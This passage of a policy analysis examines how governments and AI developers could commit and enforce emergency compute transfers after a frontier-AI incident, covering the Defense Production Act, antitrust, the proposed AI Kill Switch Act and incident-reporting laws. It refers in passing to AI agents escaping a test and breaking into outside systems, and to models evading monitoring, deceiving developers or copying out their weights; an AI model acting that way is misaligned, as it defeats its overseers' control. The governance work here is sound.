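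The easiest way to steer chips to Developer B would therefore be for the government to give B a rated contract for safety research. B could then pass the rating on to a cloud provider, without involving Developer A. This would require money, a research plan and a provider with chips that suit B's software, but not a finding that compute is scarce. B would decide whether to trust the provider with its model weights.

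Ordering A to give its chips to B would require the allocation power, and the findings it requires would be hard to make. Compute is scarce, but A could point out that the government had an easier option, and that 170,000 H100-equivalents are only about 1 percent of the AI compute running worldwide, so buying them elsewhere need not disrupt the whole market. The allocation power is easier to justify when the emergency requires something only A has, such as a secure cluster already set up for the dangerous model.

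### The Act in late 2026

The Act appears to be in force in early December 2026, but only until 11 December. Its main powers were due to expire on 30 September. *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026) moved the date to 11 December as part of a stopgap budget. The president signed the budget on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress does not appear to have passed a longer extension.

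The Defense Production Act could realistically lapse again. It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, in the middle of the Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts, but Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* argues that they can probably still place rated orders under existing framework contracts. A government worried about an AI emergency could sign such a contract for compute now, leave the quantity open, and probably still place orders under it if the Act lapsed.

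The government threatened an AI developer with the Act this year, over the use of its model rather than over chips. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and on 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reports that officials also threatened to label the company a supply chain risk. They did so on 27 February (Endrias and Rozenshtein, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, 2026). The government does not appear to have then issued Anthropic an order under the Act.

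Anthropic could have argued that Claude without its usage restrictions is a product it doesn't sell. The government could have replied that it was the same model on different terms. Rozenshtein thought the Act's broad language on allocation slightly favored the government on that point, but that forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend. An emergency clause could raise the same question if it covers lending researchers a model with its safeguards removed so they can study what went wrong. That model might count as an existing product on new terms or as a new product.

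### When cooperation looks like collusion

Competition law bans companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts treat some of these agreements, such as a deal between rivals to limit output, as illegal almost automatically, but they weigh the harms and benefits of most joint projects. Both the government and private plaintiffs can sue, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

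If five developers agreed to slow their capability research, a customer could argue that they had agreed to limit output, because better models would arrive later. A loan of chips for safety research is easier to defend. Rivals already rent chips to each other, and customers would benefit if the borrower fixed a dangerous model. The loan would be harder to defend if the companies used it to exchange details it didn't require, such as when each plans to train its next model, or if they agreed not to help a competitor outside the group.

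In its assistance clause, OpenAI promises both to help a rival make its system safe and to "stop competing" with it. The first promise is easy to defend because it looks like an ordinary joint project, but the second sounds like the kind of agreement that competition authorities exist to prevent. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield discussed the clause in *AI & Antitrust* (2021), a law-review article on the tension between safety cooperation and competition law, especially in Europe. A unilateral statement in a charter is not yet an agreement, so the legal risk would probably arise when OpenAI negotiated the case-by-case terms with a rival.

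The companies disagree about whether they need a government waiver to work together on safety. Business Today reports that Anthropic proposed a limited one. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that the three companies then in talks didn't need one. Both positions are reasonable if the companies had different plans in mind. They can share test methods and warn each other about a security flaw without much risk. A joint decision about the pace of research, which Anthropic has also called for, is much harder to defend without permission.

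If the Justice Department merely promised not to sue developers for cooperating, customers and state attorneys general could still sue them. A binding exemption would need a basis in law, which the Defense Production Act already provides.

### Voluntary agreements

Section 708 of the Act lets companies cooperate through a government-sponsored "voluntary agreement". A participant sued under competition law can defend itself by showing that it acted to carry out the agreement and followed its terms. The defence fails if the company's purpose was to break competition law. In an emergency, a participant also has a defence against breach-of-contract claims if carrying out the agreement caused the breach. A developer that cut its customers' service to supply a rival would need both defences.

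To make such an agreement, the official in charge must consult the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before approaching companies, and get the attorney general's approval to approach them. Officials then announce and chair the meetings, keep a full transcript and normally let anyone with an interest attend, but can close a meeting to protect secrets. Finally, the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

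This took almost five months during the pandemic. The president delegated the power in late March 2020, the disaster agency FEMA held a public meeting in May, and an agreement on medical supplies took effect in mid-August. The companies then worked out separate plans for particular products, such as protective equipment. By mid-August the COVID-19 computing consortium, which had no such protection, had been running for almost five months.

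A more recent example was slower, with about nine months of work before the president's memo. In June 2026 Trump authorised voluntary agreements among munitions makers. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* describes these as allowing cooperation that might otherwise count as anti-competitive. A Pentagon official had been preparing the effort since around September 2025, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

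Neither timetable fits a 72-hour deadline, so the government and the developers would have to complete the agreement before an emergency. Congress has made this easier by exempting section 708 from the Act's expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The agreement could name the clusters each company would lend, the information it may share and when cooperation must stop. Participation is voluntary, so the agreement could not oblige anyone to lend. It would remove a legal excuse for refusing, but making a provider deliver would still require a contract, a payment or a penalty.

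### Shutting a model down

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a developer to restrict or shut down a dangerous AI system. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in compute to develop, if the company offers them to outsiders and earns at least $500 million a year from them.

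The secretary could issue an order if an AI system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring or pursued a goal its developer never intended, or if its unintended conduct caused ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights, which safety researchers would need, and inspectors would check that it had complied. The developer could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court, but the order would stay in force while the secretary decided.

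Under the bill, developers might have to be able to limit a model's "compute allocation," among other measures. This could free many chips in an emergency, but the bill doesn't provide for reallocating them. After OpenAI restricted Astra in August, it used most of the freed compute for its other models, and a developer under a shutdown order could do the same. The secretary could also issue orders only to the company whose system caused the incident, not to a rival or cloud provider with spare chips.

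A company that defied an order could be fined up to 20 million dollars a day, twice the penalty in the example clause. Anthropic's revenue was about 90 million dollars a day in the first half of 2026, so if an order shut down all its models, the fine would be less than a quarter of the revenue it lost by complying. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably worry a company more than the fine.

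The bill might not cover the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and that the break-in began during a test of a model OpenAI hadn't released. The model was also unavailable to outsiders, which would remain an obstacle even if, as Lieu's supporters could argue, the test stopped being controlled once the agents escaped. The bill was still in committee in late November, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress began in January.

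Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use the power quickly enough. He also feared that companies would treat the legal minimum as sufficient and stop competing on safety. His doubt about speed applies even more to a power to reallocate chips, because a developer can stop a model with its own staff and tools, while a loan of chips also needs a recipient that is ready to use them.

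| Power | Whom it reaches | What it could do with compute | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priority order | Companies that sell computing | Put a government purchase ahead of other customers | The government must pay and have a recipient ready |
| Allocation order | Potentially any company with scarce capacity | Direct chips from one company to another | Barely used since the Korean War |
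| Voluntary agreement | Companies that join | Let rivals plan and carry out a loan | Takes months to set up, and nobody has to join |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The developer responsible for the incident | Cut a model's compute or shut it down | Doesn't direct the freed chips anywhere |

### Priority orders for chips in Europe

The 2023 Chips Act gives the European Union an emergency power over chips. If a serious shortage threatens essential sectors, member governments can declare a crisis on a proposal from the European Commission. The Commission can then order certain chip factories to prioritize crisis-related products at a fair price. The governments don't appear to have ever declared one.

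Most of the factories covered applied for a special status that brings faster permits and other support. In exchange, they accept that they may receive priority orders, so this is closer to an advance commitment than most of the US powers are. But the law covers chip production, not the use of data centres. A factory needs months to make an advanced chip, and Europe makes few of the processors that AI developers use, so a priority order would do little to help safety researchers who need compute within days.

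### The danger of favouritism

A president could use the power to direct chips to a safety team to favour a friendly company instead. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow argues that administrations of both parties have used the Act to subsidise industries they favour. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) gives a recent example, a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. These cases involve subsidies, which are easier to misuse than orders because they don't deprive anyone of a contract and so give no one a reason to sue.

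The February threat against Anthropic is more worrying for anyone who would trust the government with compute. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes Senator Warren as saying that Congress had not passed the Act to give officials "tools to extort American companies". xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work while Anthropic resisted. An official who already had the power to reallocate chips could have threatened to move Anthropic's chips to a more cooperative rival. Baker observes that the availability of a legal power is sometimes enough to get results, so the official might never have had to use it.

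Congress has considered some safeguards. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April, would limit priority and allocation orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. But the president declares national emergencies himself, so this would mostly force him to act in public. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would limit control of civilian distribution to one year, with an extension of up to 180 days. A 60-day transfer of chips would fall within that limit and could still give a favoured developer a considerable lead.

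The AI Kill Switch Act has better procedures, including a report to Congress and court review. It is also harder to use for favouritism, since the secretary could declare a false emergency to hurt a company but couldn't give its chips to a competitor. Any law that also let the government reallocate compute would lose this advantage and need stricter rules on who receives the compute.

One option is to settle those rules before anyone knows which company will benefit. Every large provider could have to supply the same percentage of its chips, and a public institute could receive them unless an independent panel chose a developer. The recipient would have to publish how it used the compute, and auditors would check that none went to capability research. These rules would make the response less flexible, and panel members could still have political sympathies. But officials would have much less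 room to reward a friend than they do under the Act's current wording.

Keeping the government out wouldn't guarantee neutrality either. The largest cloud providers have stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic, and a provider deciding alone might well help the developer it partly owns. A private contract can reduce this problem by naming the recipient in advance. It should also name a substitute, in case the recipient's own model caused the emergency.

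## Who declares an incident, and on what evidence

A contract can name the recipient of emergency compute years in advance, but someone must still decide when the emergency has begun. This could be the developer whose model caused the incident, a government body, or a panel that votes. The contract could also rely on a measured threshold, such as a number of deaths. Each of these arrangements risks false activation (activating the commitment without a real emergency) and missed activation (activating it too late or not at all in a real one).

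### The World Bank's pandemic facility

The World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016 to get money to the world's poorest countries during large outbreaks. It had two funds, called windows. The cash window held donors' money, and a steering body decided when to spend it. The insurance window could pay up to $425 million from private investors, who collected premiums but lost part of their money if an outbreak met certain numerical conditions. AIR Worldwide, a firm that models catastrophes, used World Health Organization (WHO) data to check whether an outbreak met them.

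The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives the main conditions for a coronavirus:

| Condition | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| Time since the outbreak began | At least 12 weeks |
| Total cases | At least 250 |
| Deaths in the World Bank's borrowing countries | At least 250 |
| Confirmed cases as a share of all cases | More than 20 percent |
| Spread | More than one country, with at least 20 deaths in each |
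| Growth | Exponential, in the World Bank's borrowing countries |

An outbreak had to meet all the conditions at once. WHO received the first reports of COVID-19 at the end of December 2019, so the 12-week rule alone prevented a payment before late March. The outbreak first met the growth condition on 31 March, but AIR needed data up to 13 April to confirm this and announced the result on 17 April, eleven weeks after WHO had declared an international emergency. The steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries on 27 April, and the World Bank finished transferring it by the end of September.

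Whether the payment was late depends on the measure. The poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases when the facility paid, or 0.62 percent of the world total. But Conor Meenan, a specialist in disaster finance, points out in *The future of pandemic financing* that those cases came from 59 countries, so there had been signs of a severe international crisis much earlier. He puts much of the blame on the growth condition, and adds that the facility might not have paid at all if reported cases had followed a slightly different path.

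It failed to pay from the insurance window for the Ebola outbreak that began in eastern Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people. The journalist Karin Strohecker reported that the terms for Ebola provided $45 million at 250 deaths, another $45 million at 750 and the remaining $60 million at 2,500. The death toll was high enough for $90 million, but the terms also required a set number of cases or deaths in more than one country, and nearly all the victims were in Congo. The steering body gave $50 million from the cash window instead.

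Strict conditions have a reasonable defence. Investors had put $320 million into the facility's bonds and wanted an objective, legally binding description of when they would lose it. Extra conditions also made a payout less likely, which kept premiums down. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums, and the insurance paid out almost twice that. An opinion article in Devex argues that the designers chose to wait until an outbreak was certain to become a pandemic, rather than trigger payments early and sometimes overreact. The article recommends a simpler facility that pays sooner and more often, but acknowledges that this would need more funding. Meenan doubts that investors even wanted the growth condition, since it made their risk harder to understand.

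The number of conditions, seven by Meenan's count, was itself a problem. If a real emergency had an independent 95 percent chance of meeting each one, it would meet all seven only about 70 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 7). An AI developer's lawyers might ask for a confirmed escape, a minimum amount of damage and effects in two countries. These conditions sound sensible individually but could together exclude a large share of real emergencies.

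### How sure the declaring body should be

Let F be the cost of a false activation and B the net gain from activating in a real emergency. If the probability of a real emergency is p, activating has an expected gain of pB and an expected cost of (1 − p)F. It is worth activating when the gain exceeds the cost, which happens when:

p > F / (F + B)

If B is nine times F, the threshold is 10 percent. In the example clause, F might be the roughly $2 billion in sales that Anthropic would lose by giving up a tenth of its compute for 60 days, which would make B $18 billion. If the clause were always activated at a probability just over 10 percent, almost nine in ten activations would be false, but activating would still be the right decision each time, so a declaring body that has never raised a false alarm may well be waiting too long.

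The body may also bear a private cost, R, whenever it declares an incident. A developer that announces it has lost control of a model can expect lawsuits, nervous customers and a lower share price, even if the alarm is correct. It will then declare only when pB is greater than (1 − p)F + R, so its threshold rises to:

p > (F + R) / (F + B)

An R of 3 raises the developer's threshold for declaring an emergency from 10 to 40 percent. If new evidence doubles the probability every two days, the developer will declare four days later than a neutral body would. That delay is longer than the 72 hours the clause allows for delivering the chips. These figures assume, fairly generously, that the developer cares about the public's losses as much as its own. If R reached 9, the developer would not declare even if it were certain there was an emergency.

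A recipient has the opposite bias. If Developer B gains G from receiving the chips, whether or not the emergency is real, its threshold falls to (F − G) / (F + B). With G at 0.5 that is 5 percent, and with G at 1 it is zero, so Developer B would declare an incident on almost no evidence. The chips in the example would cost about $610 million to rent, so a company short of compute would be strongly tempted. The provider shouldn't have the final word either, because it bears most of F and may receive little of B.

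### Comparing the four triggers

The best argument for letting the developer declare an incident is that it has the evidence first. In *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, an early proposal posted on a forum to invite criticism, Xiyue (2026) would have the developer spend the first six hours saving logs, recording model versions and documenting what the model did, before anyone settles on an explanation. Investigators would then check whether the behaviour was new, whether it evaded monitoring and whether any outside user received dangerous information. But a developer under commercial pressure may settle on a reassuring explanation too early, so Xiyue would not let it certify its own account and would give an independent evaluator secure access to the evidence.

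A developer also can't declare an incident it hasn't noticed, and Anthropic took three months to find its April 2026 intrusion. A developer's declaration therefore shouldn't be the only way to activate the commitment. It still makes sense to accept one, at least if the developer wouldn't receive the chips, because a company that admits to an emergency against its own interest is probably telling the truth.

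Government officials have no sales to protect, but they have other reasons to hesitate or overreact. A minister might delay a declaration to avoid alarming the markets, or make one too readily to punish a company. A technical institute is less exposed to these pressures, but it may not want to upset developers because it often depends on them for voluntary access to their models.

Xiyue would have experts diagnose the incident and officials decide what to do, since shutting down a model raises questions about costs and liberties that expertise can't settle. The officials would decide 24 to 48 hours after the incident was discovered. If the provider then had 72 hours to deliver the chips, they could arrive five days after the discovery. An advance commitment can avoid some of this delay. The parties have already decided what they would give up in an emergency, so the declaring body only has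 to answer a factual question, which an institute could do without waiting for a minister.

A measured threshold is hard to bend for political reasons. But deaths and damage are late signals, and earlier signals produce many false alarms because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a real emergency begins in one week out of a thousand, which is roughly the 5 percent a year in the earlier example. A monitoring system catches 95 percent of them and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of ordinary weeks. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real emergency is about 9 percent, just under the 10 percent threshold. If a second check, equally accurate and independent of the first, is also positive, the chance rises to about 90 percent. A single alarm should prompt an immediate second check, and perhaps a small first stage like the air fleet's, but not the whole transfer.

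Voting can reduce both errors. Suppose each of five panel members recognises a real emergency 80 percent of the time and wrongly sees one 10 percent of the time. If they judge independently, a majority will recognise 94 percent of real emergencies and raise a false alarm less than 1 percent of the time. If the vote must be unanimous, the panel will recognise only 33 percent, the same problem the pandemic facility had with its seven conditions. The gain from a majority vote also disappears if all five members rely on the same summary from the developer.

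In rough outline, a steering body approved payments from the pandemic facility's cash window, and the money then moved within days. The body's voting members were Australia, Germany and Japan, all donors. World Bank staff and WHO took part without a vote. Donors were suitable judges because they had already paid in the money and lost little by spending it. AI developers on a panel would be voting on whether to give up chips they were using, so the members should come from neither the providers nor the likely recipients.

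### What developers have to report

In late 2026, the laws on AI incidents mostly require developers to tell a government what happened. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this leads to death or injury.
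- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to produce this behaviour don't count.

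The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

These definitions would make a poor emergency trigger. A model that copied itself onto outside servers would immediately meet the trigger in the example clause, but its developer might not have to report anything in California until the model had also deceived the developer, hurt somebody or caused enormous damage. The Hugging Face break-in apparently injured nobody, so it would probably be reportable only if the agents' behaviour met the deception test.

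Other companies might not find out about a report either. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers to a confidential portal, and the law exempts their reports from public records requests. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first annual summary, which will be anonymised. The penalty for failing to report is small compared with R. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

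New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Fisher Phillips reports that developers will have 72 hours to notify the state after determining that an incident occurred. This is much shorter than California's 15 days, but a developer could delay the deadline by continuing to investigate. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought the law closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it may have similar gaps. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules, which could help close those gaps.

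The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 adds deadlines of two to 15 days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying out its own weights. The European rules match the example clause better than California's do, because a model copying out its weights can count as an incident before anyone is hurt.

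### The industry's reporting scheme

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The draft's definitions cover that summer's break-ins. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report any AI system that accesses someone else's system without authorisation, exposes confidential information or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects a problem. They would also report some near misses. A developer couldn't excuse an incident by saying that its model had mistaken a real system for a simulation.

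Members would have four business days to send SAFE a confidential report. That can mean six calendar days, so the first report might arrive after the emergency chips were due. Members would also have 30 days to publish preliminary findings where appropriate and 90 days to report on repairs. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour deadline for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. Members would have to preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions and the permissions it held, which is the kind of evidence a declaring body would need.

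SAFE was designed for learning. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares it to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation and says that it does not focus on blame or enforcement. Using its reports to trigger a transfer of compute could undermine that purpose. If a company could lose a tenth of its chips because of a report, employees would hesitate to file one, particularly about a near miss. SAFE also has no formal protection for companies that disclose damaging details. A commitment could reduce the problem by taking the same share of chips from every large provider, so that the company that reports loses no more than its rivals.

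The United States has no national reporting system for AI incidents of this kind. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries to find lessons for one. It considers whether reports should go to a regulator or another government agency, whether to include near misses, and how to combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. Companies may report more near misses to a separate agency because they have less reason to fear it, but a regulator can act on the reports it receives. An emergency commitment needs both the reports and the power to act on them, which is an argument for having one body collect reports and another declare incidents, and for requiring the first to pass serious cases to the second.

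Even a very good reporting system would not provide an emergency response. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines reporting as a one-way notice to an authority after an incident, and response as containing the incident as it happens. It warns against "assuming reporting mandates substitute for response capability" and against setting deadlines too short for a proper analysis. The advice on deadlines is good for reports but hard to follow if chips have to be reallocated within three days.

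### Who could make a declaration count

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, found "no clear thresholds" for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a warning, and governments had no shared list of warning signs. The laws and drafts since then set thresholds for reporting rather than for emergency response, so this gap mostly remains. The study also argues that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. B in the decision rule therefore shrinks with every day of delay.

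| Body | Current or proposed role | Power to declare an AI incident with legal effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receives and reviews reports | None in the reporting law |
| New York's Department of Financial Services | Will receive reports and enforce the law from 2027 | None apparent |
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Receives reports and supervises developers | Partial: it can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model |
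| SAFE (draft) | Would collect reports and recommend fixes | None |
| US and UK AI institutes | Test models, largely by agreement with developers | None, unless a law or contract provides it |
| US homeland security secretary | Could order a shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act | Only if the bill passes |

The Commission's power comes closest, although it doesn't include ordering anyone to supply compute. Under the AI Act, a scientific panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, and the Commission then decides what to do, much as Xiyue suggests.

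California's governor could proclaim a state of emergency under a different law. A 2021 bill reproduced by LegiPlex defines a state of emergency as a proclaimed condition of extreme peril from causes such as fire, epidemic or "cyberterrorism". An escaped AI system attacking computer networks might qualify. The Office of Emergency Services can pass developers' reports to the governor, but SB 53 does not require the governor to proclaim an emergency in response.

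A private commitment can work without any of these powers. AIR Worldwide had no legal authority over the pandemic facility's investors, but its report cost them $195.84 million because they had agreed to be bound by it. An AI contract could give the same role to the UK's AI Security Institute or its American counterpart. The chosen body would have to accept the role, and the contract would have to give it the right to see the developer's logs.

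Chatham House would go further and give such institutes a formal role in crises and the money to perform it. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) also describe how to design an agreement that governments can keep ready for years. They would fix its purpose and main obligations in advance, divide the rest into modules that can be matched to the crisis, and rely on existing enforcement bodies where possible. Crossing "red lines" agreed beforehand would activate particular protocols.

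There is a good reason to settle who decides before the crisis. Governments arguably cooperated poorly over COVID-19 partly because they disagreed about where it came from and whom to blame, and AI companies could easily have the same argument about a rogue agent. Governments may agree on a draft more easily if they leave enforcement and burden-sharing for later. That might work for a treaty on shutting down models, but not for a compute commitment, which has to specify who gives up how many chips.

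Wilkinson and colleagues recommend automatic emergency powers, with judicial limits and public scrutiny to prevent abuse. The pandemic facility shows the risk of making activation automatic. A compute contract could list a few observable events, any one of which would activate the commitment, and have the institute confirm only that the event happened. It could also let a panel activate the commitment in a crisis that isn't on the list.

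### Drills, appeals and automatic expiry

Both the RAND and the Chatham House studies recommend regular exercises. In a simple drill, organisers would give the declaring body logs from real incidents, mixed with harmless anomalies and invented emergencies, and count how often it was wrong and how long it took. They could start with the break-ins of 2026 and check whether the contract's wording covers them. The invented cases are important because the World Bank chose its triggers using data on past outbreaks, and COVID-19 exposed a weakness that those data had not. Organisers may also find that the institute can't read the developer's logs, which is much better to learn before an emergency.

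Appeals should not delay delivery of the chips, so a compute contract could copy the AI Kill Switch Act's rule that an order stays in force during a review. The provider would deliver the chips and could then appeal within 48 hours to a separate panel. If it won, it would get its chips back and be compensated for lost sales. The contract should also allow appeals against a refusal to declare an emergency. An outside evaluator with evidence of an emergency could demand a written decision within 24 hours and appeal a refusal to the panel. Developers who would receive the compute could abuse this right, so it would be safer to reserve it for evaluators with nothing to gain from a declaration.

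Automatic expiry makes a false activation less harmful. Suppose the transfer ends after two weeks unless the declaring body renews it, which cuts F from 1 to 0.25. If the body reliably renews in real emergencies, B stays at 9, and the threshold for a neutral body falls from 10 percent to less than 3 percent. The body can act on weak evidence because it will soon have a chance to correct itself. It might let the transfer lapse by mistake in a long emergency, so the contract should require it to vote before each deadline and publish its reasons.

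Expiry lowers the threshold much less for a developer that declares its own incidents. With R still at 3, the threshold falls only from 40 to 35 percent, because the lawsuits and the lower share price don't go away after two weeks.

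## What makes a commitment enforceable and lasting

Even after an institute declares an emergency, the provider can refuse to hand over the chips. Whether the promise can then be enforced depends largely on its legal form. A chief executive can quickly withdraw a public statement, but a statute binds the company until the legislature repeals it. Holding a developer to a promised share of its compute also requires knowing how much compute it has and how it uses it, and developers don't yet keep the records needed to establish this.

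### From a public statement to a statute

The table puts eight legal forms roughly in order of strength. It assumes a company incorporated in Delaware, as OpenAI and Anthropic both are.

| Legal form | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | What a court or regulator could do | After a change of chief executive, board or owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public statement | The chief executive | Usually nobody | Penalise a deliberate deception | New leaders can ignore it |
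| Internal policy | Executives, often with the board | Usually nobody, unless a law requires compliance | Fine the company under that law | New leaders can rewrite it |
| Board resolution | A majority of directors | The board itself, and rarely shareholders | Very little, because judges defer to directors on business decisions | Survives a new chief executive but not a hostile board |
| Corporate charter | The board and shareholders together | Shareholders | Block an act that violates the charter | Survives until an owner with enough votes amends it |
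| Contract with a named beneficiary | The parties together | The beneficiary | Award damages, and sometimes order delivery | Still binds the company, but a buyer of its chips may escape it |
| Capacity or money held by a third party | Only those the agreement names | The beneficiary, against the holder | Order the holder to release it | Largely unaffected |
| Licence condition | The licensing authority | The authority | Uphold a fine or a suspension | The authority can vet the new owner |
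| Statute | The legislature | The government, and others if the law lets them | Impose fines or order compliance | Binds every owner |

OpenAI's 20 percent pledge was a public statement. A researcher who had left another job because of the pledge might have claimed compensation, but a court would probably not have ordered OpenAI to supply the compute. Regulators can punish a company for deceiving the public, but a company that sincerely makes a promise and later changes its mind has not necessarily deceived anyone.

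Anthropic's scaling policy was harder to change because the board had to approve revisions, but the board approved the one that ended the pledge to pause. A promise made by board resolution has the same limitation. The directors can dismiss a chief executive who ignores it, but they can also drop it themselves.

Putting a commitment in a company's charter makes it harder to change. In Delaware, the board must propose an amendment and holders of a majority of the votes must approve it, unless the charter sets a higher bar. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their shareholders can also sue if directors fail to weigh the company's public purpose against profit. The shareholders suing must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth if that is less. Researchers at another developer who would receive the chips couldn't sue at all.

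How long a charter promise lasts also depends on who holds the votes. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic's seven founders will control 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters through a single special share, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust will elect most of the directors. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that four founders can decide how to cast that vote on ordinary questions. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. A fairly small group of insiders could therefore undo a promise in Anthropic's charter, but outside shareholders could not.

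If founders leave and fewer than three remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' special share disappears and the Trust has much more control. thezvi thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety, so its trustees might not defend a compute promise very strongly.

A contract gives the recipient its own right to enforce the commitment. If Developer A refuses to deliver the promised compute, Developer B can sue for the cost of renting chips elsewhere. If nobody has chips to rent, B has a better case for a court order requiring A to deliver. A judge may still hesitate to supervise a transfer between two rivals' data centres, and the 60 days could pass before the appeals are decided.

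The $10 million a day in the example clause raises a separate legal problem. American courts enforce an agreed sum if it reasonably estimates the other side's loss, but not if it is meant as a punishment. At $2.50 per H100-hour, replacing 170,000 H100s would cost B about $10.2 million a day, so the sum in the clause is defensible. But by the earlier estimate, Anthropic could lose about $33 million a day in sales by giving up a tenth of its compute. A payment large enough to outweigh that loss would be more than three times B's rental cost, and a judge could strike it out as a penalty. A payment between rivals that courts would enforce may therefore never be large enough to make the provider deliver.

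A developer can make its commitment harder to abandon by handing the resource to a third party before the emergency. US nuclear operators must guarantee, as a condition of their licences, that they can pay to dismantle their reactors, and many pay into trust funds that they don't control. A developer could similarly leave money with a trustee, or have a cloud provider set aside capacity to release to Developer B when the institute declares an emergency. Neither release would need the approval of a new chief executive.

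No American developer needs a licence to train or sell a frontier model. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic came closest to a licence condition, since the department kept the right to restore export controls if the company broke its commitments. A true licensing authority could also vet new owners, as the Federal Communications Commission does when a broadcaster changes hands. A statute would go further and bind developers that had promised nothing. But officials can fail to enforce a statute, in which case a well-funded trust could easily achieve more, and Congress can let a statute expire, as it did with the Defense Production Act in 2025.

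### The windfall clause

The most developed legal model for a promise of this kind concerns money. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, proposes that an AI company sign a binding promise to give away a large part of its profits if they became extreme, for example more than 1 percent of the world's economic output. World output was $118 trillion last year, according to the World Bank figure that Mint quotes, so that threshold would be about $1.2 trillion in annual profit. For comparison, Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion.

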